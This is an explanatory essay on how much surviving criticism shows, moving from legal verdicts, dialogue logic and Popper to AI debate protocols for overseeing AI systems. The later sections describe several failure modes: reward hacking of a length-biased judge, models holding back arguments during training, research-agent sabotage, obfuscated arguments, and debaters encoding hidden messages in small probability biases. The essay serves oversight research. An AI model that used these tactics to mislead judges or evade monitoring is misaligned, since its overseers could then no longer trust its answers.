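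The Scottish Parliament abolished the "not proven" verdict in the Victims, Witnesses, and Justice Reform (Scotland) Act 2025, passed on 17 September 2025. The change applies to new trials from 1 January 2026. In the Scottish Government's *Abolition of not proven verdict*, the justice secretary said that the verdict left complainers without clarity and could stigmatise the accused. The Law Society of Scotland's *Concerns remain as new era begins with not proven abolition* defends the verdict as a safeguard against miscarriages of justice. The mock jurors were less likely to favour conviction when "not proven" was available, but the researchers could not know whether the people this would save from conviction would be innocent.

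The same Act changed the majority needed for a conviction. *Criminal juries and verdicts* (2025), the part of the Act that covers this, requires at least ten of fifteen jurors to favour a guilty verdict. Otherwise, the jury must find the accused not guilty. If only nine jurors favour a guilty verdict, however certain they are, the accused receives the same verdict as someone whom all fifteen believe to be innocent.

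### Winning one game

An acquittal shows that this prosecutor, with this evidence, did not succeed. In logic, we can say exactly what it would take to show that no opponent could succeed. In 1958 the German logician Paul Lorenzen presented a way to test statements through a debate between a proponent, who asserts a thesis, and an opponent, who challenges it. Krabbe, in *Dialogue Logic Restituted*, sets out the rules. For the four commonest kinds of compound statement they are:

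| Statement | How to challenge it | How to defend it |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | Pick either half | Assert the half that the challenger picked |
| A or B | Ask which | Assert either one |
| If A, then B | Concede A | Assert B |
| Not A | Concede A | Derive an absurdity |

The proponent may also question the opponent's concessions in the same way. In Lorenzen's version, she may assert a simple statement (one without "and", "or", "if" or "not") only after the opponent has conceded it. She wins if she can answer a challenge with such a statement, because the opponent cannot dispute what he has granted.

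Let A be "Mara visited her sister" and B be "Mara came home by train". The proponent's thesis is that if A and B, then B and A. One game goes like this:

1. The proponent asserts the thesis.
2. The opponent challenges it by conceding "A and B".
3. The proponent asserts "B and A".
4. The opponent picks the first half, B.
5. The proponent may not assert B yet, so she questions the concession in step 2 and picks its second half.
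6. The opponent has to concede B.
7. The proponent asserts B and wins.

If the opponent had picked A in step 4, the proponent would have asked for the first half of his concession and won in the same way. He has no other options, so she has a winning strategy, which is a way of playing that wins against every possible reply. On Lorenzen's approach, having a proof means having such a strategy.

Now suppose the thesis is "if A, then A and B". The thesis is false if Mara visited her sister and came home by car.

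1. The proponent asserts the thesis.
2. The opponent challenges it by conceding A.
3. The proponent asserts "A and B".
4. The opponent picks A.
5. The proponent asserts A, which he conceded in step 2, and wins.

The opponent should have picked B, since he had not conceded it and the proponent could not make him do so. She broke no rules and answered the only question he asked, so a spectator who saw only the moves might think she had defended her thesis well.

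Krabbe considers a longer contest in which the opponent may go back and try another challenge. This would save an opponent who realises that he picked the wrong half, but not one who never thinks of B. Krabbe therefore distinguishes five achievements, from weakest to strongest:

1. The proponent wins one line of argument.
2. She wins every line that this opponent can think of.
3. She has a winning strategy against anyone who makes the same concessions.
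4. She has one, and the concessions are ones that people in her circle generally accept.
5. She has one whatever the opponent concedes.

He objects to the weaker achievements only when someone passes them off as stronger ones. The proponent of "if A, then A and B" can reach the second level against a careless opponent but never the third. A barrister who has answered every point the prosecution raised is also at the second level, because a proof must answer every possible objection and not just those that somebody made.

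"Every possible objection" means every objection that the rules allow, and people can disagree about the rules. Suppose the proponent defends the thesis "A or not-A" and the opponent asks which one holds. He has conceded nothing, so she may not assert A. She asserts not-A instead, and he challenges that by conceding A. If the rules now let her change her first answer to "A", she wins and the game yields classical logic; otherwise she loses and it yields intuitionistic logic. Lorenzen pointed out that a change in the rules would give classical logic.

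### Prover and Skeptic

The philosopher Catarina Dutilh Novaes describes the proofs that mathematicians write as conversations between two imaginary people, Prover and Skeptic. Prover asks Skeptic to grant some premises, then puts forward statements that are supposed to follow from them. Skeptic can offer a counterexample, a case in which the premises are true and the statement is false, or ask Prover to explain a step. Only Prover speaks in a written proof, but a good author has already dealt with what Skeptic would have asked.

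If every step preserves truth, Skeptic can never find a counterexample, and Prover has a winning strategy. But the absence of counterexamples is not enough to convince anyone. Prover could state the axioms of arithmetic and go straight to Fermat's Last Theorem. The theorem does follow, so no counterexample exists, but Skeptic could not tell this step from a mistake. Skeptic may therefore ask for steps small enough for a reader to check.

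A critic's failure to find a counterexample can be very misleading when there is no proof. Consider the claim that n² + n + 41 is prime for every whole number n from 0 upwards. A critic who tries 0, 1, 2 and so on will get forty primes in a row before reaching n = 40, which gives 1,681, or 41 × 41. By contrast, someone who has followed the proof that √2 is irrational doesn't need to test any fractions, because the proof covers all of them.

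Readers can be wrong about whether an argument is a proof. Laplace's explanation of the moon's motion was accepted as correct until Adams found an error in its mathematics. When mathematicians accept a long argument as a proof, part of their evidence is that competent people have looked for a mistake and found none. The argument may answer every objection, but their confidence that it does comes from a finite number of readings.

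### Popper on surviving tests

Scientists cannot prove that a general theory will pass every future test, so they can judge it only by the tests it has already passed. Karl Popper, the philosopher who made refutation central to his account of science, thought that passing tests never makes a theory probable. He called a theory "corroborated" when it survives a severe test. A test is severe if the theory predicts something we would not otherwise expect, as Einstein's theory did when it predicted how much the sun would bend starlight. A theory's degree of corroboration depends on how it has performed in tests so far.

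Popper had two main reasons for distinguishing corroboration from probability. First, scientists want theories with a lot of content, and the more content a theory has, the more ways it can be false. "All planets move in ellipses" is less probable than "Mars moves in an ellipse", but much more valuable to have tested. Second, a law covers infinitely many cases, so he thought its probability must be zero, and passing a finite number of tests cannot raise it.

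Van Eemeren and Grootendorst find no fallacy in corroboration, since a scientist who calls a hypothesis corroborated concludes only that nobody has shown it to be false. But Wesley Salmon objected that a report on past tests gives us no reason to rely on a theory in the future. An engineer choosing between two theories of metal fatigue, for example, wants to know which will be right about the next bridge. Popper answered that it is rational to act on the best-tested theory, though we have no assurance that it will succeed. It is hard to see why this is rational if past success is no evidence of future success.

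Bayesians, who treat degrees of belief as probabilities and revise them by a rule called Bayes's theorem, reply that passing a test does make a theory more probable. If a theory T implies a result E, the theorem gives:

P(T given E) = P(T) / P(E)

Suppose T starts with a probability of 0.1. If E had a probability of 0.9 before the test, observing it raises the probability of T only to 0.11. If E had a probability of 0.2, the probability of T rises to 0.5. In the Bayesian calculation, a severe test in Popper's sense is therefore one with a small P(E), and passing it raises the probability of T more.

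The calculation requires T's initial probability to be above zero, and Popper held that it is zero for laws. His argument is not compelling, because infinitely many rival laws can each have a positive probability, for example 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, without the total exceeding 1. Bayesians have more trouble with P(E), because it depends partly on what unlisted rivals would predict. Popper was right that surviving a severe test need not make a theory more likely true than false. A theory with an initial probability of 0.001 that becomes a hundred times as probable still has a probability of only 0.1.

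### How much survival is worth

The Bayesian reasoning applies to any claim that survives a critic, whether the critic is a laboratory, a barrister or Socrates. We need three numbers. Let p be the probability that the claim is true before the critic examines it. Let c be the chance that the claim survives if it is true, and s the chance that it survives if it is false. Then:

1. The probability that the claim is true and survives is p × c.
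2. The probability that it is false and survives is (1 − p) × s.
3. It survives in one of these two ways, so the probability that it survives is pc + (1 − p)s.
4. The probability that it is true, given that it has survived, is the first of these as a share of the total:

P(true given survival) = pc / (pc + (1 − p)s)

Suppose that Mara's alibi is as likely to be true as false, and that a true alibi has a 95 per cent chance of surviving a week of investigation. If the detective is so thorough that only 5 per cent of false alibis survive, then p = 0.5, c = 0.95 and s = 0.05. The alibi's probability rises to 0.475 / (0.475 + 0.025), which is 0.95. If half of all false alibis get past the detective, it rises only to 0.475 / (0.475 + 0.25), or about 0.66. With c kept at 0.95, other starting points give:

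| Probability before | s = 0.05 | s = 0.5 | s = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.68 | 0.17 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.66 | 0.50 |
| 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.90 |

In the last column, false claims survive as often as true ones, so survival is not evidence either way. The two arguments about God are probably like this, if people would have failed to find a proof of God's non-existence whether or not God exists. Walton's added premise, that somebody would have found the evidence if there were any, is the opposite extreme. It makes s zero, so a claim that survives is certain. For most real critics, s is somewhere between these extremes.

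How strongly a claim's survival supports it depends on how well the critic can tell true claims from false ones. Let c be the chance that a true claim survives and s the chance that a false one does. A debater who can defeat nine out of ten claims, whether true or false, has c = 0.1 and s = 0.1, so the claims that survive are no more likely to be true than the rest. In AI debate, completeness and soundness are meant to keep c high and s low when the honest side argues well.

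A critic who rarely objects without good reason but overlooks many errors can be much more informative when a refutation succeeds than when it fails. Suppose again that an alibi is as likely to be true as false, and that the detective misses half of all false alibis but wrongly breaks only 5 per cent of true ones. If the detective breaks an alibi, the probability that it is false is 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.025), or 0.91. If the detective fails to break it, the probability that it is true is only 0.66.

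Some critics are more reliable when they pass a claim than when they reject it. A very harsh referee might reject 80 per cent of sound papers and 99 per cent of unsound ones. If half the papers are sound, those the referee passes are 95 per cent likely to be sound, but those the referee rejects are only 55 per cent likely to be unsound.

Surviving an attempt at refutation can even count against a claim. A truthful suspect may muddle the times, while a liar has rehearsed the story. If 60 per cent of true alibis survive questioning but 70 per cent of false ones do, the probability that an alibi is true falls from 0.5 to 0.46 when it survives. The same may happen wherever people choose their false claims because they are hard to refute.

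A second critic, like a repeated medical test, helps only by noticing things the first does not. If two detectives each miss half of all false alibis, an alibi that survives both is 78 per cent likely to be true when their misses are independent, and 66 per cent likely when the second always agrees with the first.

We rarely know c, the probability that a true claim survives an attempt at refutation, or s, the probability that a false one does. "Nobody has refuted it" may describe a theory that hundreds of physicists have tried to overturn, or a remark in a book that nobody has read, for which c and s are both close to 1. We can sometimes estimate them by giving the critic claims we already know to be true or false, as researchers have done with the judges in AI debates. For example, a publisher might insert twenty false statements into a manuscript before sending it to a fact-checker. If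 the fact-checker misses ten, s is roughly 0.5 for errors of that kind. It may be much higher for the author's own errors, since the publisher could insert only statements that somebody already knew to be false.

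## AI debate: what a win is meant to show

Using known errors to test a critic is harder when an AI system's claims draw on more knowledge than any available checker has. In AI debate, a second system of similar ability acts as the critic, and a weaker judge decides between the two.

In the protocol that Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018:

1. Both systems receive a question.
2. Each states an answer, and they may give the same one.
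3. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. A judge reads the exchange and picks a winner, under an instruction such as "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing."
5. One side's gain is the other's loss, and training adjusts both systems to win more often.

Suppose two AI systems are debating where a judge should go on holiday, and one says Alaska while the other says Bali. The judge prefers Bali because it is warmer, until the first system points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time. The second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. They continue until one of them has nothing left to say that would change the judge's mind. Nobody lists all the advantages of both places. After training, the developers can skip the debate and just ask for an answer, because a system whose answers were challenged in training should open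 with one it can defend.

AI debate depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues say that only experiments can show whether this holds in a given setting. They tried an informal game in which two people argue about whether a photograph shows a cat or a dog, before a judge who cannot see it. Each player may reveal one pixel. If the honest player says that a certain spot is the cat's green eye, the liar has to explain the green some other way, perhaps as a blade of grass. But then there should be more green above or below it, and if there isn't, the liar needs another story. A lie has to fit every fact the opponent might raise, so a single fact that doesn't fit is enough to refute it. Irving and colleagues found it extremely difficult to lie in this game, though a photograph may be a favourable case, since one pixel can decide the dispute.

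### One game out of a million

*(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) compares debate to a board game. It observes that we can treat a two-player game as a debate about who wins, although few questions come in that form.

Suppose a defender claims that White can force a win from a certain position. Six turns remain, White moves first, and there are ten legal moves at every turn, so the game can continue in a million (10⁶) ways. To settle the question, the defender plays White and a critic plays Black. The judge needs to know only the rules and looks only at how this one game ends.

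Without a critic, the defender would have to show that White's plan wins whatever Black plays. The plan gives White one move at each of three turns and must cover ten possible replies at each of Black's three turns, so the defender would have to show that all 1,000 possible endings are wins for White. The debate plays out only one ending, which the critic's moves help to select. If White's plan fails anywhere, a good enough critic will steer the game there.

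Whether the judge reaches the right verdict depends on how well both sides play:

| | White can force a win | White cannot force a win |
|---|---|---|
| Both sides play perfectly | The defender wins | The critic wins |
| Only the defender makes a mistake | The critic may win, although the claim is true | The critic wins |
| Only the critic makes a mistake | The defender wins | The defender may win, although the claim is false |

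A debater can win one game without having a winning strategy, so how much a win shows depends on how often players make mistakes. Suppose the claim is as likely to be true as false, and the side that is right has three turns, each with only one good move, and loses if it misses any of them. If it finds the good move nine times out of ten, it wins 73 per cent of games. By the formula for claims that survive a critic, a claim whose defender has won is then 73 per cent likely to be true. At 99 per cent accuracy per move, the figure rises to 97 per cent. With twenty turns per side instead of three, it falls to 82 per cent, so debaters must be more accurate in longer debates for a win to show as much.

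Irving and colleagues point out that an amateur who watches two professionals play one game of Go can tell which is probably the better player without being able to judge their moves. But a much better player may win even from a losing position, so the result is good evidence about the position only if the players are about equally strong. This is one reason to use two copies of the same model in a debate.

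### What an opponent adds

The 2018 paper states the benefit of debate in terms of complexity theory, the study of how much time and memory problems require. To represent a judge who can do only a modest amount of checking, it replaces the human judge with a computer program that runs in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length.

Such a judge can handle problems in the class NP with one advocate and no opponent, because every "yes" answer has a proof short enough to check. For example, if the question is whether 30,031 is the product of two smaller numbers, the advocate can answer "59 × 509" and the judge can multiply them. If no such numbers existed, nothing the advocate said would pass the check. Researchers call this single-advocate arrangement consultancy, and it is enough for problems like this one.

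The claim about White is different, because the full argument for it has a thousand endings. With sixty turns left instead of six, it would have 10³⁰. No judge can check them all, but an opponent can pick out the one that matters. Each extra turn lets the debate deal with a more complicated kind of claim:

| Who speaks | What the defender has to establish |
|---|---|
| One advocate | There is an argument that the judge accepts |
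| A defender, then a critic | There is an argument that the judge accepts whatever the critic replies |
| Both, for many turns | There is an argument such that, for every reply, there is a further argument such that, for every further reply, and so on, the judge accepts |

Debate can decide every problem in PSPACE if both sides play perfectly and the number of turns may grow polynomially with the length of the question. PSPACE is the set of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. It contains all of NP, and computer scientists think it is much larger. It includes perfect play in games with a limited number of turns, and enormous counting problems.

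Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, in *Writeup*, a report on research at OpenAI in 2019, illustrate the method with a debater who claims that there are nine primes up to 20. In fact there are eight. Such a debate could go like this:

1. The defender says that there are five primes up to 10 and four from 11 to 20.
2. The critic disputes the five.
3. The defender divides them into three up to 5 and two from 6 to 10.
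4. The critic disputes the two.
5. The defender says that they are 7 and 9.
6. The critic disputes 9, and the judge finds that 9 is 3 × 3.

The judge only has to check that the parts add up and whether one number is prime. A dispute about the number of primes up to a billion would take about thirty halvings. If the total is wrong, at least one part must be wrong, so an honest critic always has something to dispute. If the total is right and the defender divides it honestly, every part is right too, and the critic has no good objection.

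Irving and colleagues offer the theorem only as an analogy. They don't expect practical systems to solve every problem in PSPACE, and the theorem assumes debaters with unlimited computing power. It shows that a judge can reach the right verdict on an argument without being able to follow all of it.

### Completeness and soundness

The prime-counting debate works because honesty can win on either side. Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, describe this with two properties of a protocol:

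- Completeness: if the claim is true, an honest defender can win whatever the critic does.
- Soundness: if the claim is false, an honest critic can win whatever the defender does, or at least can do so with overwhelming probability.

Either property is easy to get without the other. A judge who always rules for the defender makes the protocol complete, and one who always rules for the critic makes it sound. With both properties, and perfect play, the defender wins if and only if the claim is true. The argument from a defender's win to the truth of the claim is itself a reductio:

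1. Suppose that the defender has won but the claim is false.
2. By soundness, the critic had a way of playing that would have beaten any defence.
3. The critic played as well as possible, and so won.
4. But the defender won, which contradicts line 3. So the claim is true.

Completeness supports the matching argument that a claim is false if its defender loses. Soundness and perfect play together serve the same purpose as the premise Walton added to arguments from ignorance, that someone would have found the evidence if it existed.

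Lines 2 and 3 are auxiliary premises, however, so the culprit problem arises again. Anyone who doubts the claim can accept that the defender won and conclude that the protocol was unsound or that the critic played badly. The proof of soundness may rule out an unsound protocol for an idealised judge, but it doesn't show how well a particular critic played.

### What the guarantee assumes

The proof shows only that a winning reply exists, but the critic also has to be able to find it. Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, object that most earlier theory analyses the game with a known judge and ignores how the debaters learn to play it. They also doubt that advanced AI will be able to solve the hardest problems in classes like PSPACE, and expect its advantage over people to come largely from what it has learned about the world. Even a critic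 who knows that an argument contains an error may be unable to locate it, in which case the argument is called obfuscated.

Training could also weaken the critic. Irving and colleagues describe a possible cycle in which both systems learn to be honest, then forget how to expose lies because they no longer encounter any. One system can then go back to lying and win for a while.

The judge also has to be right about the last step. People tend to accept bad arguments for conclusions they already believe, and in a debate about a long mathematical proof the final step may contain terms the judge has never seen. A critic can exploit such weaknesses as easily as a defender can. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) describe training a model to criticise solutions to mathematics problems. At first, its criticisms kept getting longer and it won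 almost every debate, because the judge, a weaker model, favoured length. The researchers had to impose a word limit. A protocol that is complete in theory can therefore fail honest defenders in practice.

Even occasional wrong verdicts during training can cause a system to make many more mistakes. Lechner and colleagues construct problems in which a system can keep its mistakes to d or fewer if every verdict is right, but k wrong verdicts force it to make a number of mistakes proportional to d × k. By contrast, a system that learns from labelled examples can often reduce its error rate to about the rate of wrong labels. The constructed problems are worst cases, and experiments are needed to find out how often real judges go wrong.

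The claim also has to depend on each of its parts being right. A total does, since one wrong part makes it wrong unless another error cancels it out. Other claims can be true even when one part is wrong. In an example from Li and colleagues, we would accept a statistical assumption if most of the sound papers on the subject supported it. If a defender says that 66 out of 99 papers do, and the critic shows that one of the 66 is worthless, 65 remain and the claim is still true, so a judge who ruled for the critic would be wrong.

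Ambiguity can also break the connection between a claim and its parts. Barnes and colleagues ran debates about physics puzzles, including one about an iceberg with a large air bubble inside it. A debater argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg's displacement increases, so the water spills over. If "the iceberg" means only the ice, its displacement does increase, but the water need not spill over. If it includes the air, an increase in displacement would make the water spill over, but displacement does not increase. Whichever step the honest debater attacked, the dishonest one could choose the meaning that made that step true. The researchers addressed this with cross-examination, which lets a debater question copies of the opponent from earlier in the debate. These copies don't know which step is now under attack, so they cannot adjust their answers to protect it.

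### When both answers are wrong

Refuting one of two answers in a debate can establish the other only if one of them is right. Suppose the question is how many primes there are up to 20, and one debater is assigned the answer 7 and the other 9. The first can show that the other's list of nine includes a number that isn't prime. The second can refute 7 by naming eight primes. Both refutations are sound, since the correct answer is 8, but a judge who has to choose will still declare one of the answers correct. Because the answers are contraries, meaning they can't both be true but can both be false, the verdict shows at most who argued better.

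The 2018 protocol doesn't build in this problem, since it lets both systems choose their answers and even agree. Many later experiments assign the answers because this makes the judge's accuracy easy to measure. That causes no problem when the experimenters know that one of the two options is correct, but on a question nobody can answer yet, both could be wrong.

Barnes and colleagues tell the judge to assume that at least one debater is completely honest. They admit this may be false, but argue that it doesn't matter what the judge does when both are lying, because honesty is still the best strategy as long as it beats every dishonest strategy more than half the time. This is a good argument about which habits training will reward if the debaters can choose their answers, because either of two liars could then do better by switching to the truth. It doesn't help a debater who has to defend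 7, or make the verdict in a debate between two liars more reliable. The speaker in *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, said that researchers had not explored enough how to choose between two wrong answers so as to push a model in the right direction.

The *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* describes a plan in which two debaters defend assigned answers, but the judge can declare no winner if neither makes a complete and convincing case. This helps when the judge can recognise that both cases are bad, but a judge who has just heard one answer convincingly refuted may not notice that the case for the other is also bad.

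A more thorough solution is to debate a single answer. In experiments by Kenton and colleagues, one copy of a model solves a problem, another criticises the solution, and the judge decides only whether the final answer is correct. "It is correct" and "it is not correct" are contradictories, so one must be true. Rejecting an answer does not reveal the right one, but training can still discourage the model from giving wrong answers.

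The critic in that design gets a higher reward whenever the judge rejects an answer, so it has a reason to attack good answers as well as bad ones. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) lets the critic agree or disagree with the proposed answer, so both sides can win or lose together and neither has to defend a position it would reject. But the two systems may then agree on a false answer, and the judge would hear no argument against it.

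### From winning debates to an honest system

Developers want to know whether a system trained in this way will be honest when they use it, and for that a sound protocol is only one premise. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, set out what else would have to be true. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use. Theirs concerns an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it, for example by producing false results. They define honesty as giving correct answers, so a sincere mistake counts against the agent as much as a lie does. The argument has four main claims:

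1. Training has brought the agent close to perfect play in the debate game.
2. An agent that plays this well gives wrong answers in at most a small fraction of cases.
3. The fraction stays small once the company starts using the agent.
4. So few wrong answers could not cause unacceptable harm.

The first claim could fail even if the agent wins nearly all its debates. A model might deliberately avoid certain strong arguments during training, so that training never reinforces them. Since the critic is usually a copy of the same model, it might hold back the same arguments. Buhl and colleagues would need evidence that the agent has not held back any winning arguments, and they say nobody yet knows how to get it.

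For the second claim, they imagine a procedure that would take far too much work to carry out, in which judges hear every possible argument and counterargument. In the board game, this would mean going through all million continuations. The debate has to give the same result as this procedure, and the procedure has to give true results. Obfuscated arguments threaten the first requirement. The protocol they have in mind also needs stability, meaning that slightly wrong estimates along the way don't change the final answer.

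Whether the procedure gives true results depends on the judges. Their random mistakes should average out over many debates, but shared biases won't, and could still mislead the judges after they had heard everything. Some truths may also be hard to defend step by step, such as an experienced researcher's sense of which project is worth pursuing. So even a perfect debate establishes only what these judges would conclude if they could hear the whole argument. Socrates had a similar problem, since an error that everyone in Athens shared would have survived his questioning.

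The company would support the third claim by continuing to hold debates about the agent's work and retraining it on the results. It would support the fourth by keeping the agent in a datacentre with no outside connection and resetting it after each job. If the agent takes 10,000 actions on one job and gets 0.1 per cent of them wrong, it takes about ten wrong actions. Buhl and colleagues assume that each could be as harmful as possible, so the work is safe enough only if ten such actions could not add up to serious sabotage. The argument fails where a single wrong action could be disastrous, however good the debates are.

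The paper concluded that its argument was not strong with the techniques of 2025. Li and colleagues have since strengthened the part about the debate protocol, using a new protocol that makes honesty the best strategy on each question, not just on average. Their result still takes human judgement as given, so it does not address the problem of biased judges.

### Choosing among true statements

Buhl and colleagues also noticed that a research paper could mislead even if every claim in it was true, and that a debate about whether it contained false claims might not reveal this. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) examine this problem mathematically in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, asking what a debater can convey to the judge besides the verdict without reducing its chances of winning.

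In one of their examples, two systems debate whether a bridge is unsafe. The bridge is unsafe, and the honest debater could prove it in several ways. Suppose this debater also wants to suggest that neglected maintenance caused the damage. It can choose evidence that points towards neglect, such as rusted bolts, and leave out equally good evidence that doesn't. The judge correctly concludes that the bridge is unsafe, but may also form a view about who is to blame, which nobody has debated. The opponent gains nothing by correcting that impression, because the cause of the damage doesn't affect whether the bridge is safe.

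Their mathematical model uses a protocol from *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023), in which the debater reports a probability at each step of a long computation. The critic makes its own estimate and objects if the two are too far apart. Since both estimates come from random samples, the protocol must tolerate small differences. The debater can therefore add a small amount to every report if some hidden statement is true, and subtract it if the statement is false.

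A single report reveals almost nothing about the hidden statement, but many together can reveal it. Suppose a coin lands heads either 51 or 49 per cent of the time. Ten tosses are too few to tell which, but ten thousand should give about 5,100 heads or about 4,900, with chance variation of typically only about 50. Holland and colleagues prove that the information disclosed also builds up, growing at least in proportion to the number of rounds until there is little left to disclose. The debater's chance of winning hardly changes as long as each adjustment is small enough.

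The theorem measures how much the judge could learn from the transcript, not how far the transcript would mislead anyone. The hidden message in the model may even be true. But the debater chooses what to convey, and neither completeness nor soundness restricts that choice, because both concern who wins. If a company keeps the transcripts and lets people rely on them for other purposes, a correct verdict doesn't guarantee that the rest of what they learn is accurate or balanced.

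Irving and colleagues suggested telling judges to punish misleading statements once the other side exposes them. That could work for the rusted bolts if the opponent had a reason to complain, but a tiny adjustment to a probability looks like ordinary sampling error. Holland and colleagues instead let the critic object to the average error over a run of recent rounds. Averaging mostly cancels random errors but preserves a steady bias in one direction, so checking a hundred rounds together can reveal a bias about a tenth the size of one detectable in a single round. The judge has to do more work to settle these objections, and the proof covers only debaters who keep biasing their probabilities in the same direction.

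## Arguments too large to refute, and protocols designed to handle them

If a protocol is sound, an honest critic has a winning reply to every false argument, but the critic may be unable to find it. Barnes and Christiano reported in *Debate update* (2020) that this often happens when people debate. Their team had people debate physics problems in front of judges who had passed a test of critical reasoning but had got at least one easy physics question wrong. Debaters defending the wrong answer found they could build a long argument containing a fatal error that neither side could locate, which Barnes and Christiano called an obfuscated argument. As far as they could tell, a debater could build one for every physics question they had been studying.

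### Knowing that there is an error without knowing where

Their simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two primes. A quick test shows that the number is not prime, but does not reveal its factors. Suppose that neither debater can find them. The dishonest one picks some number X and argues:

1. RSA-2048 has no prime factor smaller than X.
2. It has no prime factor larger than X.
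3. So it has no prime factors.

The critic knows that claims 1 and 2 are not both true, but cannot tell which to reject. Anyone who could always tell could also factor the number by repeatedly dividing the range. This is the culprit problem, and in a longer argument there are more claims that could be false.

Barnes and Christiano also give a general recipe for defending a false claim, F. The debater picks a statement A that both sides think is as likely to be true as false, and asserts both A and "if A, then F". In logic, "if A, then F" is false only when A is true and F is false. So exactly one of the assertions is false, the second if A is true and the first if A is false, and the critic has no idea which.

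The debater can then defend each assertion in the same way. To defend A, the debater picks another even bet, B, and asserts "if B, then A" and "if not B, then A". If A is true, both are true, and if A is false, exactly one is false. After ten rounds of splitting, the argument consists of 1,024 statements, one of which is false, and the critic thinks each is equally likely to be the false one.

The debaters in the experiments worked less formally. They looked for a sub-claim that would probably be true if their answer was right, had about an even chance of being true if the answer was wrong, and sounded like something an honest person would say.

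A critic can be sure that a conclusion is wrong and still not see where the argument fails, because experts often know things in a form that doesn't help them check somebody else's reasoning. A physicist who has worked through hundreds of similar problems may see at once that an answer is wrong. But an argument for laypeople can't use the physicist's concepts, so it is much longer and follows a different route. Barnes and Christiano think that experts can justifiably be 90 per cent confident of far more answers than they could support in a reasonable time with an argument that a layperson could check.

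### A thousand steps and ten checks

Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps, its conclusion depends on all of them, and one is false. A critic who has time to check only ten steps, chosen at random, has a 1 per cent chance of finding the false one.

If the claim had a 50 per cent chance of being true beforehand, and a correct argument always survives, then surviving these ten checks raises that chance to 50.25 per cent, by the formula for claims that survive a critic. The critic would have to check 950 steps without finding an error to raise it to 95 per cent.

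The judge needs a rule for what to do when the critic says that there is a flaw somewhere but cannot point to it:

| An unlocated flaw counts for | False claim, 1,000 steps | True claim, 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| the defender | The defender wins 99 times in 100 | The defender wins |
| the critic | The critic wins | The critic wins, by alleging a flaw that isn't there |

The first rule rewards obfuscation, and the second prevents anyone from establishing a claim that needs a long argument. The judge cannot choose the rule to suit the case, because honest and dishonest arguments look almost the same. Every step the judge checks in an honest argument is correct, but so is nearly every step checked in a dishonest one.

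Asking the judge to weigh probabilities does not help much. When Barnes and Christiano wrote out honest arguments for their physics problems, they had around 30 steps with less than half of the argument done. The judge often had to be at least 99 per cent confident in a single step to favour the honest side on it, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably unreasonable.

An honest debater could try to persuade the judge that if the argument had a flaw, someone would have found it by now. Barnes and Christiano think this would work for RSA-2048, because a judge can learn that checking the proof behind a primality test is much easier than finding a factor. They are less hopeful about physics, where a debater may be confident that an argument is easy to check because of an intuition that is hard to explain.

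Random checks are more likely to expose a false conclusion if only many errors could make it false. Suppose at least 100 of the 1,000 steps would have to be wrong. Ten random checks would then expose a false conclusion about 65 per cent of the time. Barnes and Christiano concluded that we can trust an argument only if it is small enough for someone to search, or robust enough to be right unless it contains many errors. Later researchers have worked on both kinds of argument.

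### Writing out the whole argument

In 2023 Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras dealt with arguments small enough to search. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, they propose this protocol:

1. The defender writes out every step of the argument.
2. The critic reads it all and names one step as wrong.
3. The judge checks that step and nothing else.

The protocol relies on cross-examination, and in this version the judge can question copies of a debater, as the debaters can. The judge can also look up any part of the written argument without reading the rest, so a debater who changes the story will contradict a copy or the written record.

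If human judgements are consistent, the honest side always wins, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The protocol is called "doubly efficient" because the honest side needs only slightly more computation than it would take to solve the problem alone, and the number of human judgements stays fixed however long the argument is. If an AI system drafts a contract of several hundred pages, for example, a lawyer would have to rule on only a few disputed sentences.

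Another version handles uncertain judgements, where people may disagree. For example, a system reviewing studies of whether caffeine helps students learn might leave one out because of a flaw in its method. It must then state how likely a person is to agree that the flaw is there, say 75 per cent. If the critic objects, human raters look at the study, and the defender wins if the share who agree is close enough to 75 per cent. The honest side is guaranteed only to win at least 60 per cent of debates, but repeating the debate and taking the majority verdict makes the result more reliable.

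The number of human judgements is fixed, but it can still be large. If a change of one percentage point in people's answers can change the final probability by at most one point, the protocol's formula requires about 20 million human answers to settle one disputed step. Mathematicians seldom try to keep such constants small in a proof, so a practical version could probably need far fewer, but the theorem does not show how many.

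The protocol avoids obfuscated arguments because the critic can check all 1,000 steps, so it covers only problems where the defender can write out the whole argument and the critic can read it. Barnes and Christiano had already remarked that anyone who could do this could skip the debate and have a model trained to imitate human judgement check both sides' arguments for mistakes. The protocol does provide a way to train such a model with few human judgements, but it does not help with arguments of a trillion steps, the kind that originally made debate attractive.

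### How little the judge has to read

Cross-examination can leave the judge with very little to do. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) count how many bits (binary digits) a judge has to read. In their main construction, the defender writes down the result of every elementary operation in a long calculation, and the critic writes down the position of a wrong result. The judge reads that position, the result recorded there and the two inputs it came from.

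With 1,024 operations, the position takes 10 bits (2¹⁰ = 1,024), and the judge reads 13 bits in all. Doubling the length of the calculation adds one bit, so the judge reads 23 bits for a million operations and only 43 for a trillion.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that this works for every problem that debate can decide efficiently. The number of bits the judge reads grows only with the logarithm of the question's length. In their example, the question is a million bits long and the judge would need to read about 20 bits. That is close to the minimum if the answer depends on every bit of the question. Their construction may require somewhat more reading, depending on how long the judge's own checking would have been.

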